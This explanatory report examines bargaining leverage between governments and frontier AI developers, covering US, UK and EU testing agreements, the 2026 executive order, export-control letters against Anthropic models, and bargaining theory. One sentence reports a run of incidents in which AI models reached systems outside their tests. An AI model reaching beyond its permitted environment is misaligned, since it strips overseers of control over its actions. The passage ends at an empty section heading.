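# Bargaining leverage in voluntary agreements between governments and AI developers

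## The parties and their agreements, 2023 to 2026

Governments oversee the most capable AI systems largely by negotiation. No national statute in the United States or the United Kingdom requires a company to let officials test a new model before it goes on sale. Officials instead ask to do so, and the two sides agree on who tests the model, when customers can use it and what the company promises in return. The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act of 2024, but companies can choose whether to sign the code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act.

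Leverage is a party's ability to move a voluntary agreement towards the terms it prefers. Both sides have some. A government may be able to hold back a product that a company has already paid to build, while the company has models, engineers and information that the government cannot easily get elsewhere. The dispute is over whether the power to delay a release gives governments more influence than their safety concerns justify.

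### The parties and what they want

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Building one takes so much money and computing power that only a few companies try. The American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Their main interest is commercial. They want to release a model when they think it is ready and to choose who gets it first. Until the summer of 2026, they made those choices themselves. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by ChinaTechNews, Anthropic and OpenAI decided which companies and agencies received their most powerful models, and often included large corporate customers.

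At least one developer has asked for more oversight. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in an essay of June 2026 that governments should regulate frontier models much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with compulsory technical testing. In November he went further, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, calling for mandatory tests by agencies or organisations that they license, outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to the companies, and a bar on training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Anthropic has an interest in such rules, because a rule that binds every company puts it at less of a disadvantage than a restraint it observes alone. Still, its position affects any judgement of who gave way to whom, because a company that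 has asked for compulsory testing concedes little by accepting it.

The American side consists of several parties. The White House sets policy through the president's chief of staff, the National Cyber Director and the president's science and technology adviser. The Commerce Department has the testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The main security agencies are the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects classified systems, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian federal networks. In a commentary on the executive order of June 2026, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that the director of the NSA, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, decides which models fall under the order's early review.

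These bodies have several conflicting aims. The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) commits the administration both to deploying the best technology rapidly and to protecting government and private networks from attack. CAISI's officials want to know what the models can do and how American systems compare with foreign ones. Agencies also want to use the models themselves, which makes the government a customer for the products it examines. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum, issued three days after the order, that directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

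CAISI has the most direct experience of testing, but it is small. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that CAISI had funding of $10 million a year and no permanent head. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the unit. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. By late October 2026, the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. FedScoop uses the new name in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. This report uses the older name because most of the agreements carry it.

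The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has roughly eight times CAISI's budget, according to Associated Press figures. It also tests models by agreement with their developers, but has no legal power to demand such an agreement. A House of Commons select committee listed this as one of ten gaps in British safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The MPs had heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge whether their own systems meet them. The committee asked for a separate regulator with power to delay or prohibit deployment.

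Ministers meanwhile rely on persuasion. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and to work with UK AISI on new standards, and offered them the institute's expertise in independent evaluation. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as Britain's way of keeping in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, and thought its path was delicate as calls for regulation grow.

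The European Commission, the European Union's executive, can back its bargaining with a statute. The AI Act puts duties on companies that place general-purpose models on the European market, and the Commission can fine a company that breaches them up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission mainly wants a code of practice to make enforcement easier. Signatories accept a common method of showing compliance, so officials have less to argue over in each case.

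### The terms and the agreements

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a developer makes to a government or in public, without a statute requiring it. In the best-known early example, seven companies promised the Biden White House in July 2023 that they would make sure their products were safe before releasing them. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press at the time that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

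Pre-release access allows a government body to test a model before customers receive it. CAISI is the standard example. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced CAISI's May 2026 agreements, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models.

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few chosen users first and to others later. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, to a small group of partners under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic staged that release on its own initiative, but a developer may also stage one because a government has asked it to.

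The table lists the main arrangements. The date for the August 2024 testing agreements comes from MeriTalk, a publication on government technology.

| Date | Arrangement | Parties | Main promise | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | US government; seven companies, among them Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Test models for safety before release | None; voluntary |
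| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | British and South Korean governments; 16 companies | Publish safety frameworks; withhold models whose risks exceed the company's own limits | None; voluntary |
| August 2024 | First US testing agreements | CAISI's predecessor; OpenAI and Anthropic | Give access to major new models before and after release | Voluntary agreements |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | European Commission; companies that choose to sign | Follow common methods on transparency, copyright and safety | Signing is voluntary; the AI Act's duties bind non-signatories too |
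| May 2026 | New US testing agreements | CAISI; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Allow evaluation before and after release | Voluntary agreements |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | US agencies; developers that choose to take part | Offer agencies early access for up to 30 days | Directs agencies; creates no licence requirement |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | US government; Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | None; voluntary |

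In Executive Order 14409, the president directed his officials to design a framework that developers could join. The order is not an agreement, but the table includes it because it set the terms of the invitation to developers.

The legal force of the American arrangements has barely changed in three years, though their subject has changed. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, but President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from AI safety, which means making systems act in accordance with human values, towards AI security, which concerns threats such as cyberattacks. The Accord of September 2026 followed a run of incidents in which models reached systems outside their tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super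 Intelligence' Safety Accord* records that it created no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Officials met the signatories again on 3 December to set dates for some of the controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Membership also varies between the agreements. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the Accord. Meta signed the Accord but was not part of the testing agreements that CAISI announced in 2024 and May 2026. Nvidia, which signed the Accord, mainly makes chips. A company can stay out of any of these arrangements without breaking American law, and the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to join the framework under the June order.

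### Three things under negotiation

Governments and AI companies bargain over three separate matters, which press reports tend to group together as "AI oversight." The power to delay affects each one differently.

One subject of negotiation is the general rules: which models count as risky, what tests they face and who decides. Several companies usually take part, the talks run for weeks or months, and the companies may not have a finished product waiting on the result. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House reviewed the framework that followed the June order with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August, then declined to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, called the secrecy "baffling". It also makes the bargaining hard to study, because outsiders cannot compare what the companies accepted with what officials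 first proposed.

The parties also have to settle the terms of access for testing, such as whether evaluators get the model before its release, whether the developer switches off its safeguards for them, and who else in government may examine it. The 2024 agreements promised access before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan. NIST says that developers now frequently provide models with safeguards reduced or removed, that evaluators from across government may take part, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The public record does not show whether, or how much, the companies resisted these terms.

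Governments also negotiate with individual companies over the date and scope of a particular release, usually close to the day the company hoped to start selling the product. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer. The same month, the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which according to Fortune effectively took them off the market until Anthropic had strengthened their security. By July, sources were telling CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could have the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that it does not give approvals for private companies' releases. The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because a request that a company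 feels unable to refuse can work like an approval requirement without being one in law.

Trump signed the order on 2 June and gave officials 60 days to design the framework, so the disputes over these releases began before the general rules were ready.

A threat of delay is strongest in talks over a release, where each day of delay hurts the company. Officials can also use it in talks on the other two subjects by making a release date depend on them, for instance by asking for wider testing access in return for an earlier launch. A claim that they did so needs its own evidence, because a company may have signed the Accord without any threat to hold up a product, and may have had a product delayed without promising something else to get it released.

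### The argument to be tested

Shortly after the June order, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm that advises AI companies, wrote that it remained an open question whether the government might use the timeline for early review to "impose soft mandates or leverage concessions from AI model developers".

The cost of delay is what a party loses each day that agreement or release is postponed. A threat is credible if the party making it would find it worth carrying out after the other side refuses. A concession is something a party agrees to do that it would not have done without the negotiation. In November 2026, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this a significant concession, but it does not count as one here because the company presented the delay as its own decision. The safety case is the evidence and reasoning about how dangerous a model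 is and what precautions its release requires.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Delay costs the developer more than it costs the government.
2. The government can credibly threaten to delay a release.
3. The developer has no good alternative to an agreement, and no appeal that would bring a decision in time to help.
4. The developer therefore concedes more than the safety case supports.

Conclusion: the power to delay a release gives the government disproportionate influence over the terms.

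The argument depends mostly on premise 4. The claims about cost, threats and alternatives describe how much leverage the government has, but officials with a lot of leverage can still ask only for what the evidence warrants. A company may therefore give way without giving too much. If OpenAI accepts three weeks of testing because it fears six, the testing is excessive only if the model needed less than three.

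## How bargaining theory explains leverage

Since 1950, economists have modelled how two parties divide a gain that neither can get alone. Their models define the costs, threats and alternatives in the argument about delay more exactly. They also lead to a rough upper limit on what a party can obtain by threatening delay. The dollar figures in the examples are illustrative, not estimates of any real company's losses.

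### Fallbacks and the gain from agreeing

A party's fallback is what it gets without an agreement. The gain from agreeing is the deal's total value to both sides minus the total value of their fallbacks. Almost any way of splitting that gain leaves both sides better off than no deal, so wanting a deal doesn't determine its terms.

Most later work on bargaining starts from the solution in *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). Nash imagined two rational bargainers with equal skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences, and listed some conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet. The two should not settle for one deal if another would make both of them better off. If their positions are interchangeable, they should do equally well. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change the outcome. The only outcome that meets all the conditions is the deal that maximizes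 the product of the two sides' gains, with each side's gain measured from its own fallback. If the parties can pay each other in money, each gets its fallback plus half the total gain.

Suppose a deal is worth a combined $100 million to a developer and a government. The table shows how the split changes with each side's fallback.

| Developer's fallback | Government's fallback | Gain from agreeing | Developer ends with | Government ends with |
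|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| −$40 million | $0 | $140 million | $30 million | $70 million |
| −$40 million | −$40 million | $180 million | $50 million | $50 million |

In the middle row, the government can make the developer lose $40 million if the talks fail. The threat alone moves $20 million from the developer to the government, or 50 cents for each dollar of threatened harm, so the government never has to carry it out. In the bottom row, the government would also lose $40 million if the talks failed, so its advantage disappears. In general, the developer gets half of the amount left after adding its own fallback to the value of the deal and subtracting the government's fallback. The argument about delay therefore begins with the claim that delay hurts the developer more, because under Nash's assumptions a delay that hurt both sides equally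 would not change the terms.

Nash's 1950 paper covered only the simpler case in which neither party can affect the other without its consent. A government that can hold back a finished product can affect the developer without its consent. Nash extended the theory to threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In the extended version, as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe it in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989), each side first announces what it will do if the talks fail. These announcements fix the fallbacks from which the two then bargain. The result holds only if both sides are bound to do what they announced.

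Gains are also hard to compare because governments and AI companies rarely pay each other for concessions. They trade access, dates and promises, which is closer to barter. In Nash's barter example, Bill and Jack swap items such as a book, a bat and a pen. The best trade gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5, but nobody can say who did better because each gain is measured on a personal scale and the two scales have no common unit. Putting dollar prices on concessions would allow a comparison, but no market sets a price for concessions such as two extra weeks of testing.

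### Patience

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the negotiation process, which Nash left out. Two players have to agree on how to divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counter-offer one period later. The offers can alternate forever, but each player would rather have the same slice sooner.

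A discount factor measures this impatience as the fraction of its value that a deal keeps if it comes one period later. Suppose the two sides exchange offers weekly, and the factor is 0.90 for the developer and 0.99 for the government. A deal next week is then worth 90% as much to the developer as the same deal today, and 99% as much to the government.

The developer makes the first offer. It needs to give the government only what the government could get by refusing and waiting a week for its own turn. If it offered less, the government would refuse, and there is no reason to offer more. The government reasons the same way when its turn comes. Let x be the share that the developer keeps when it proposes, and y the share that the government keeps when it proposes. Then:

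1 − x = 0.99 × y

1 − y = 0.90 × x

Solving the two equations gives x = (1 − 0.99) / (1 − 0.90 × 0.99), so the developer gets about 9% of the gain and the government gets about 91%. If both factors are 0.95, the same formula gives the developer about 51%. The extra point above one half comes from making the first offer. This advantage is also small in the unequal case, where the developer's share would fall only to about 8% if the government made the first offer.

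Each side's share of the gain depends on how impatient it is relative to the other. When offers follow each other very quickly, a developer that loses value from delay ten times as fast as the government gets one-eleventh of the gain.

The developer's factor reflects everything that makes a later deal worth less to it, such as lost sales and customers who move to a rival. The government's factor reflects the weeks its agencies go without the model and any political damage from seeming to obstruct an industry it wants to promote. With the numbers above, the developer is in a great hurry. At 0.90 a week, a deal keeps only 35% of its value to the developer after ten weeks, compared with 90% for the government. Whether real developers are in a similar position depends on how much they lose from delay.

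The answer also depends on how the model treats the cost of waiting. Rubinstein studied a version in which each side loses a fixed sum for every period without a deal. If the side with the lower cost makes the first offer, it gets everything being divided, even if its cost is only a dollar lower. This extreme result is awkward because lost daily sales look a lot like a fixed cost.

Real people also turn down lopsided offers. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* reports an experiment in which the players had unequal discount factors. Learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome, and the model that fitted the data allowed for a bias towards refusing unfair offers. A developer's executives might refuse an offer of 9% for the same reason, although they answer to shareholders.

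Parties may settle because they are impatient or because they fear that the talks will collapse, for example after a serious incident or a court ruling. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, modelled both motives and showed that each leads to a version of Nash's solution. If the risk of collapse matters much more than delay, the more patient side loses its advantage, and each side gets what it would have after a collapse plus about half of the gain from agreeing. A government that can easily wait therefore has less leverage if it also fears that the talks might suddenly end.

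### Outside options

An outside option is the best thing a party could do if it left the talks for good. A developer might release the model without the government's agreement or sell a weaker version, and a government might use another company's model. A good outside option strengthens a party's position in a different way from the ability to wait, though people often treat the two as the same kind of strength.

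Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argued that an outside option has no effect on the deal unless the party would take it. Suppose the developer and the government are equally patient, so the developer expects about half the gain from an agreement. An alternative worth 30% of the gain doesn't help it, because the government knows the developer would not give up 50% for 30%. If the alternative is worth 60%, the government has to offer 60% to stop the developer from taking it. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested this prediction in a laboratory, where it did well against the conventional method, which counts every outside option as part of the fallback.

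A modest alternative therefore helps a party most when it would otherwise do badly. The hurried developer in the earlier example expected 9% of the gain. With an alternative worth 30% of the gain, it gets about 30%, because it would now leave rather than accept less. The argument's third premise, that the developer has no good alternative, matters because without that minimum, the developer's terms depend on how long it can wait.

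This is consistent with Nash's arithmetic, where any worsening of the developer's fallback moved the terms, as long as the fallback means what each side gets while the disagreement lasts. In Binmore and colleagues' example of wage talks during a strike, the right starting point is what the workers and the company receive while the strike continues. Holding back a release moves the terms because it cuts what the developer earns during the talks, but closing off an alternative that the developer would never have used doesn't move them. These results are fragile because, according to the survey, small changes in the rules, such as when a player may walk out, can produce several possible outcomes instead of one.

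### When a threat is credible

A developer that hears that officials may hold back its release has to judge whether they would do it. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) distinguishes threats that the threatener would want to carry out from threats that he would not. A company that says it will match a rival's price cut would want to do so because matching is in its interest. But if a union threatens to strike over a few cents an hour, the strike would hurt both sides. Once the threat has failed, the union has no reason to strike, so the threat works only if the union has committed itself to striking in advance.

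A government's threat to delay a model is easiest to believe when safety concerns justify the delay. Officials who believe that a model would help criminals break into hospital networks want to hold it back whatever the developer offers, so their threat is already credible. But suppose officials think the model is safe and threaten delay to win wider testing rights over future models. If the developer refuses, a delay would gain them nothing in this case and would keep the model from their own agencies. This is a reason to doubt that delay threats regularly win concessions beyond what safety concerns justify.

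Governments can make a threat believable even when carrying it out would hurt them. Schelling's central point was that a negotiator can gain strength by giving up the freedom to back down. Reputation is one way to do this. The same officials negotiate with several developers and will meet each of them again when the next model is ready. If they back down once, every company learns from it, so they may carry out a threat even when doing so hurts them more than it helps in the case at hand. Law can also keep a government from backing down. Schelling observed that an executive negotiating under limits set by Congress can hold a firm position if everyone knows that Congress won't change the law in time.

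A negotiator can also stake his public reputation on a demand, but only if outsiders can see both the demand and the result. The White House chose not to publish the framework that followed the June order, which makes this tactic harder for both sides.

The agreed scope of a negotiation also affects leverage. Schelling noted that some threats work only if the party making them can attach them to an ordinary negotiation about something else. In his example, two countries are negotiating over tariffs on cheese and cars, and one threatens to raise a tariff on another product. The threatened country is protected if its delegation has no authority to discuss other products. By the same reasoning, officials who are allowed to discuss only a model's dangers during a release review would find it hard to ask for something unrelated.

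The threatened party has other defences. According to Schelling, the best is to act before the other side makes the threat. A developer could also commit itself to a launch date, for instance by signing delivery contracts, so that officials know a threat can no longer change its plans. This is risky because officials who have already committed themselves to the threat may carry it out, and then both sides lose.

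Schelling's account also weakens the first premise of the argument. A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt its maker more than its target. The driver of a new car can threaten to ram an old one, and the threat will succeed if the other driver believes it. Nash's rule that equal losses cancel out applies when both sides can bind themselves and then split the gain evenly. If only the government can bind itself, it could win a concession by threatening a delay that would hurt the government more than the developer.

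### How much a delay threat can buy

The most that a threat of delay can buy follows from comparing what the developer loses by refusing with what it loses by conceding. If it refuses, there is some chance that officials carry out the threat, and each day of delay then has a cost. If it concedes, it bears the cost of the concession for certain. A developer that cares only about its average loss will accept a concession only if the concession costs no more than:

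probability that officials carry out the threat × cost per day × days of delay

If a developer faces a 50% chance of a 30-day delay that would cost it $20 million a day, the most it would give up to avoid that risk is 0.5 × $20 million × 30 = $300 million. It would accept terms that cost it $250 million, but would risk the delay rather than accept terms that cost it $350 million.

The probability here is the developer's own estimate, which may be too high if officials bluff well. The formula counts only delay that the developer can avoid by conceding. If testing would take 10 of the 30 days in any case, only the other 20 days count, and the ceiling falls to $200 million. If conceding only reduces the chance of a 30-day delay from 50% to 20%, the ceiling is $180 million. A legal limit on the length of a review would also lower the ceiling. However, a company that could not survive a long delay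 might pay more than the ceiling to remove the risk.

The actual concession may be well below the ceiling. Suppose that each dollar the developer gives up is worth a dollar to the government, and that the two sides split the gain evenly, as in Nash's solution. If carrying out the threat would cost the government nothing, the concession is half the ceiling, or $150 million. If the government could expect to lose $100 million by refusing to settle, the concession falls to $100 million, and if it could expect to lose $300 million, the concession is zero. The concession is closer to the ceiling when the developer is more impatient or faces a final offer from officials who really cannot change it.

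Even a concession at the ceiling may be smaller than the safety case supports. If proper precautions for the model in the example would cost $400 million, a government whose only leverage was the threat of delay could not obtain them in full.

### Agreements made under threat of legislation

A government can also threaten a law that would apply to the whole industry. Environmental economists have studied this situation in detail because governments often ask polluters to cut emissions voluntarily while a stricter law is under discussion. Segerson and Miceli modelled such agreements in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), and published their work in a journal as *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998).

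Suppose a law would cost a firm 100 and has a 30% chance of passing. The firm expects to lose 30 if it refuses a voluntary agreement, so it will accept terms that cost it up to 30. If lobbying cuts the chance of the law to 10%, the firm will accept terms that cost it no more than 10. The government, in turn, won't accept terms worth less to it than the chance of getting the law. Segerson and Miceli found that when the government bargains with a single firm, some agreement always makes both sides better off. One reason is that a voluntary agreement can be more flexible than a law and cheaper to administer. Each side's patience, fallback options and power to commit then determine where the terms fall between the two sides' limits.

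Firms lobby to change the chance of legislation, and Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, modeled that chance as the outcome of a lobbying contest. A developer that lobbies Congress while negotiating with the White House can therefore affect the bargain through both. Glachant (2004) found that if the polluter lobbies Congress and the voluntary agreement is not legally binding, the agreement never reaches the level of protection that would be best for society. It can still do better than the law that a lobbied Congress would pass, so a weak voluntary agreement does not prove that legislation would have been stronger.

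A threat to legislate gives officials little leverage over a company that wants the law. This applies to Anthropic on compulsory testing, if Amodei means what he has written in support of it.

A threat of legislation also lets some companies rely on others. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that has to meet a joint emissions target or face a tax. Each firm would like the others to make the cuts, yet some still find it worthwhile to join the agreement. AI developers could behave similarly, since a company that stayed out of a voluntary agreement would still benefit if the signatories' efforts persuaded Congress not to act. A company threatened with a delay to its own model can't rely on others in this way, because it alone would bear the consequences of refusing. That makes such a threat more precise than a bill and easier to use selectively.

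### Investment and hold-up

Leverage can change over time even if nobody's preferences do. Suppose a developer is considering spending $1 billion to train a model that should earn $1.5 billion. Before it starts, it would turn down any terms that cost it more than $500 million, because it would lose money overall. Once it has trained the model, the $1 billion is gone either way, so it would accept terms costing almost $1.5 billion rather than shelve the model. Economists call it hold-up when one side demands better terms after the other has made an investment that it cannot recover. A company that expects hold-up will invest less or ask for firm promises before it spends the money.

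*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes the best-known political version of this idea, which Raymond Vernon set out in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A multinational company has the advantage while it is deciding where to invest, because the host country wants its money and skills. After the company has built a plant that it can't easily move, the advantage shifts to the host government, which imposes more conditions and makes the original bargain obsolete.

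Frontier AI fits this pattern in part. A developer that negotiates general rules before training can still change its plans, but one that negotiates a week before launch has already spent the money on training. A government could therefore get more from the same request at the later date, even if no one has learned anything new about the model's dangers.

But a mine can produce for decades, while newer systems overtake a frontier model within months. The developer soon has to decide what to build next, and officials who want early access to the next model have a reason not to push too hard over the current one. Hold-up can also work against a government. An agency that has rebuilt its work around one company's model has made an investment of its own, and the company can ask for better terms when the contract comes up for renewal.

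*Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* argues that international investment agreements now protect investors against the renegotiation Vernon described, so governments have to get the original contract right. These agreements only protect foreign investors, however, so an American developer could not use one against the US government.

### Where the models fail

In Rubinstein's basic model, the parties agree at once. Each can work out what the other would accept, so neither gains by waiting. Real talks often take much longer, and the usual explanation is that the parties don't know enough about each other. A developer knows its own launch costs better than officials do, and it may hold out to show that it can wait. Officials may hide how badly they want the model.

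Delay can also happen when both sides are fully informed. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) model a negotiation in which the players' actions during a disagreement affect what each gets until they agree. They found that fully rational players may take time to agree. This resembles a dispute in which officials can restrict a product and the company can withhold cooperation while they talk.

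In standard bargaining models, delay is pure waste, but evaluators conducting a safety review use the time to test the AI model. A three-week wait before a release may be a bargaining tactic or just the time the tests take. The length of a delay is therefore weak evidence of pressure unless one also knows what the evaluators did during it.

The bargaining models also mostly describe a single deal between two parties, while developers and governments negotiate again with every new AI model. A developer that could afford a $100 million concession today may refuse it because it expects the same demand at each of its next five releases. The ceiling formula would not account for this because it includes only one delay.

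The number of parties also matters. Binmore and colleagues describe an example with three players who take turns making offers. If the players are patient enough, any division of the pie can be an outcome. Talks that involve several agencies and half a dozen companies have no obvious solution like the ones Nash and Rubinstein found for two parties.

The public is not a party in any of these models. *Aspects of the Political Economy of VAs*, which deals with voluntary agreements on energy and the environment, compares who takes part in such agreements with who takes part in making laws. Legislation involves the elected legislature directly, and interest groups can join the public debate, whereas a voluntary agreement usually leaves the matter to government agencies and the industry. Binmore and colleagues say that their theory has little to do with what a just agreement would be. A developer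 and a government could both gain by skipping a week of tests, the company through earlier sales and the agencies through earlier use of the model, and bargaining theory would count that as a successful deal even though the public bore the extra risk.

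## Who can delay a release, and what delay costs each side

A threat to delay a release gives a government leverage only if the government can carry it out. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models off the market within hours. The European Commission can also restrict a model, but its procedure is slower, and the UK's testing institute cannot block a release. The table ranks the main means of pressure by legal force.

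| Means | Who uses it | What it does | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | US Commerce Department | Requires a licence before any foreign person gets access to a model | Binds the company at once |
| AI Act enforcement | European Commission | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | Binds the company after a procedure |
| Supply-chain designation | Pentagon | Keeps a company's products out of defence work | Binds the Pentagon and its contractors; does not stop a release |
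| Review under Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other US agencies | Gives officials up to 30 days with a model before its first release | Voluntary |
| Informal request | Any official | Asks for a later or narrower release | None |
| Testing by UK AISI | British government | Lets evaluators test a model and advise its developer | None |

### Review under Executive Order 14409

The White House order of 2 June 2026 concerns models with advanced cyber capabilities. It directs agencies to develop classified tests and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models reach that threshold and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Only cyber capabilities count, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not make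 a model covered.

A participating developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and it can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30-day period therefore ends at the first step of a staged release. The order does not limit the time between that step and general sale.

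Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that the order leaves "trusted partners" undefined. The law firm also expects that, because the tests are classified, developers of models with strong cyber skills will have to ask the government whether the order covers them.

The order's disclaimer of any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models gives developers limited protection. It restricts only what officials may build under one section of the order, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by statute, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The order also gives companies no right that they could enforce in court, so if a review ran to 40 days, the developer could not sue to end it on the basis of the order. Nor does the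 order specify what happens on day 31. The detailed framework might settle that point, but it was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

By itself, then, the order gives officials very little power to delay anything. A company can decline to take part and release its model.

### The export-control letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods and technologies companies need a licence to export, usually through published rules. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for particular transactions. BIS normally uses these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.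 Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a letter takes effect immediately and that BIS does not have to publish a draft and take comments first, as agencies normally do when they make rules.

On 12 June, Commerce sent Anthropic such a letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

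The shutdown was worldwide because Anthropic's systems could not check users' nationality, and the company may be fixing that. The law firm HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data. If Anthropic can check nationality when the next such letter arrives, it can keep selling to Americans and will lose less business.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The regulation is an odd basis for a ban that also covered Canadians,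 and Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

More basically, using a model over the internet may not count as an export at all. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares model access with ordinary software. The regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer could work backwards from it to the source code.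 It is hard to see, then, why access to a model should count as an export because someone might use its answers to train a copy.

Rozenshtein thought the government's position was at least plausible on its face. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an answer containing working attack code might qualify. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that the letter targeted the models themselves and named no controlled item that the models' answers would help build.

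The government has published no standard for models either. AI developers have no figure for cyber capabilities equivalent to the published performance level at which a chip needs a licence. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could publish one in a category it keeps for newly controlled items. For now, a developer cannot check in advance whether its model would prompt a letter, or whether officials treat its rivals the same way. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that CAISI does the Commerce Department's risk assessments, but the Associated Press reported that CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

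Companies can get only limited help from the courts. *50 U.S.C. § 4821* exempts most export-control decisions from the federal law that sets procedures for agencies and lets companies challenge arbitrary decisions. A company can still argue that BIS went beyond its statute or violated the Constitution, but these are narrower claims. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, filed a lawsuit on 23 June arguing that BIS had gone beyond its statute. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented Legion. No court ruled on whether the letter was lawful.

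A legally doubtful power can give a government as much leverage as a secure one if it takes effect at once and the dispute ends before a judge rules. The doubts may still restrain officials, because if they used the power carelessly and lost in court, they could no longer threaten any developer with it.

### Requests and procurement

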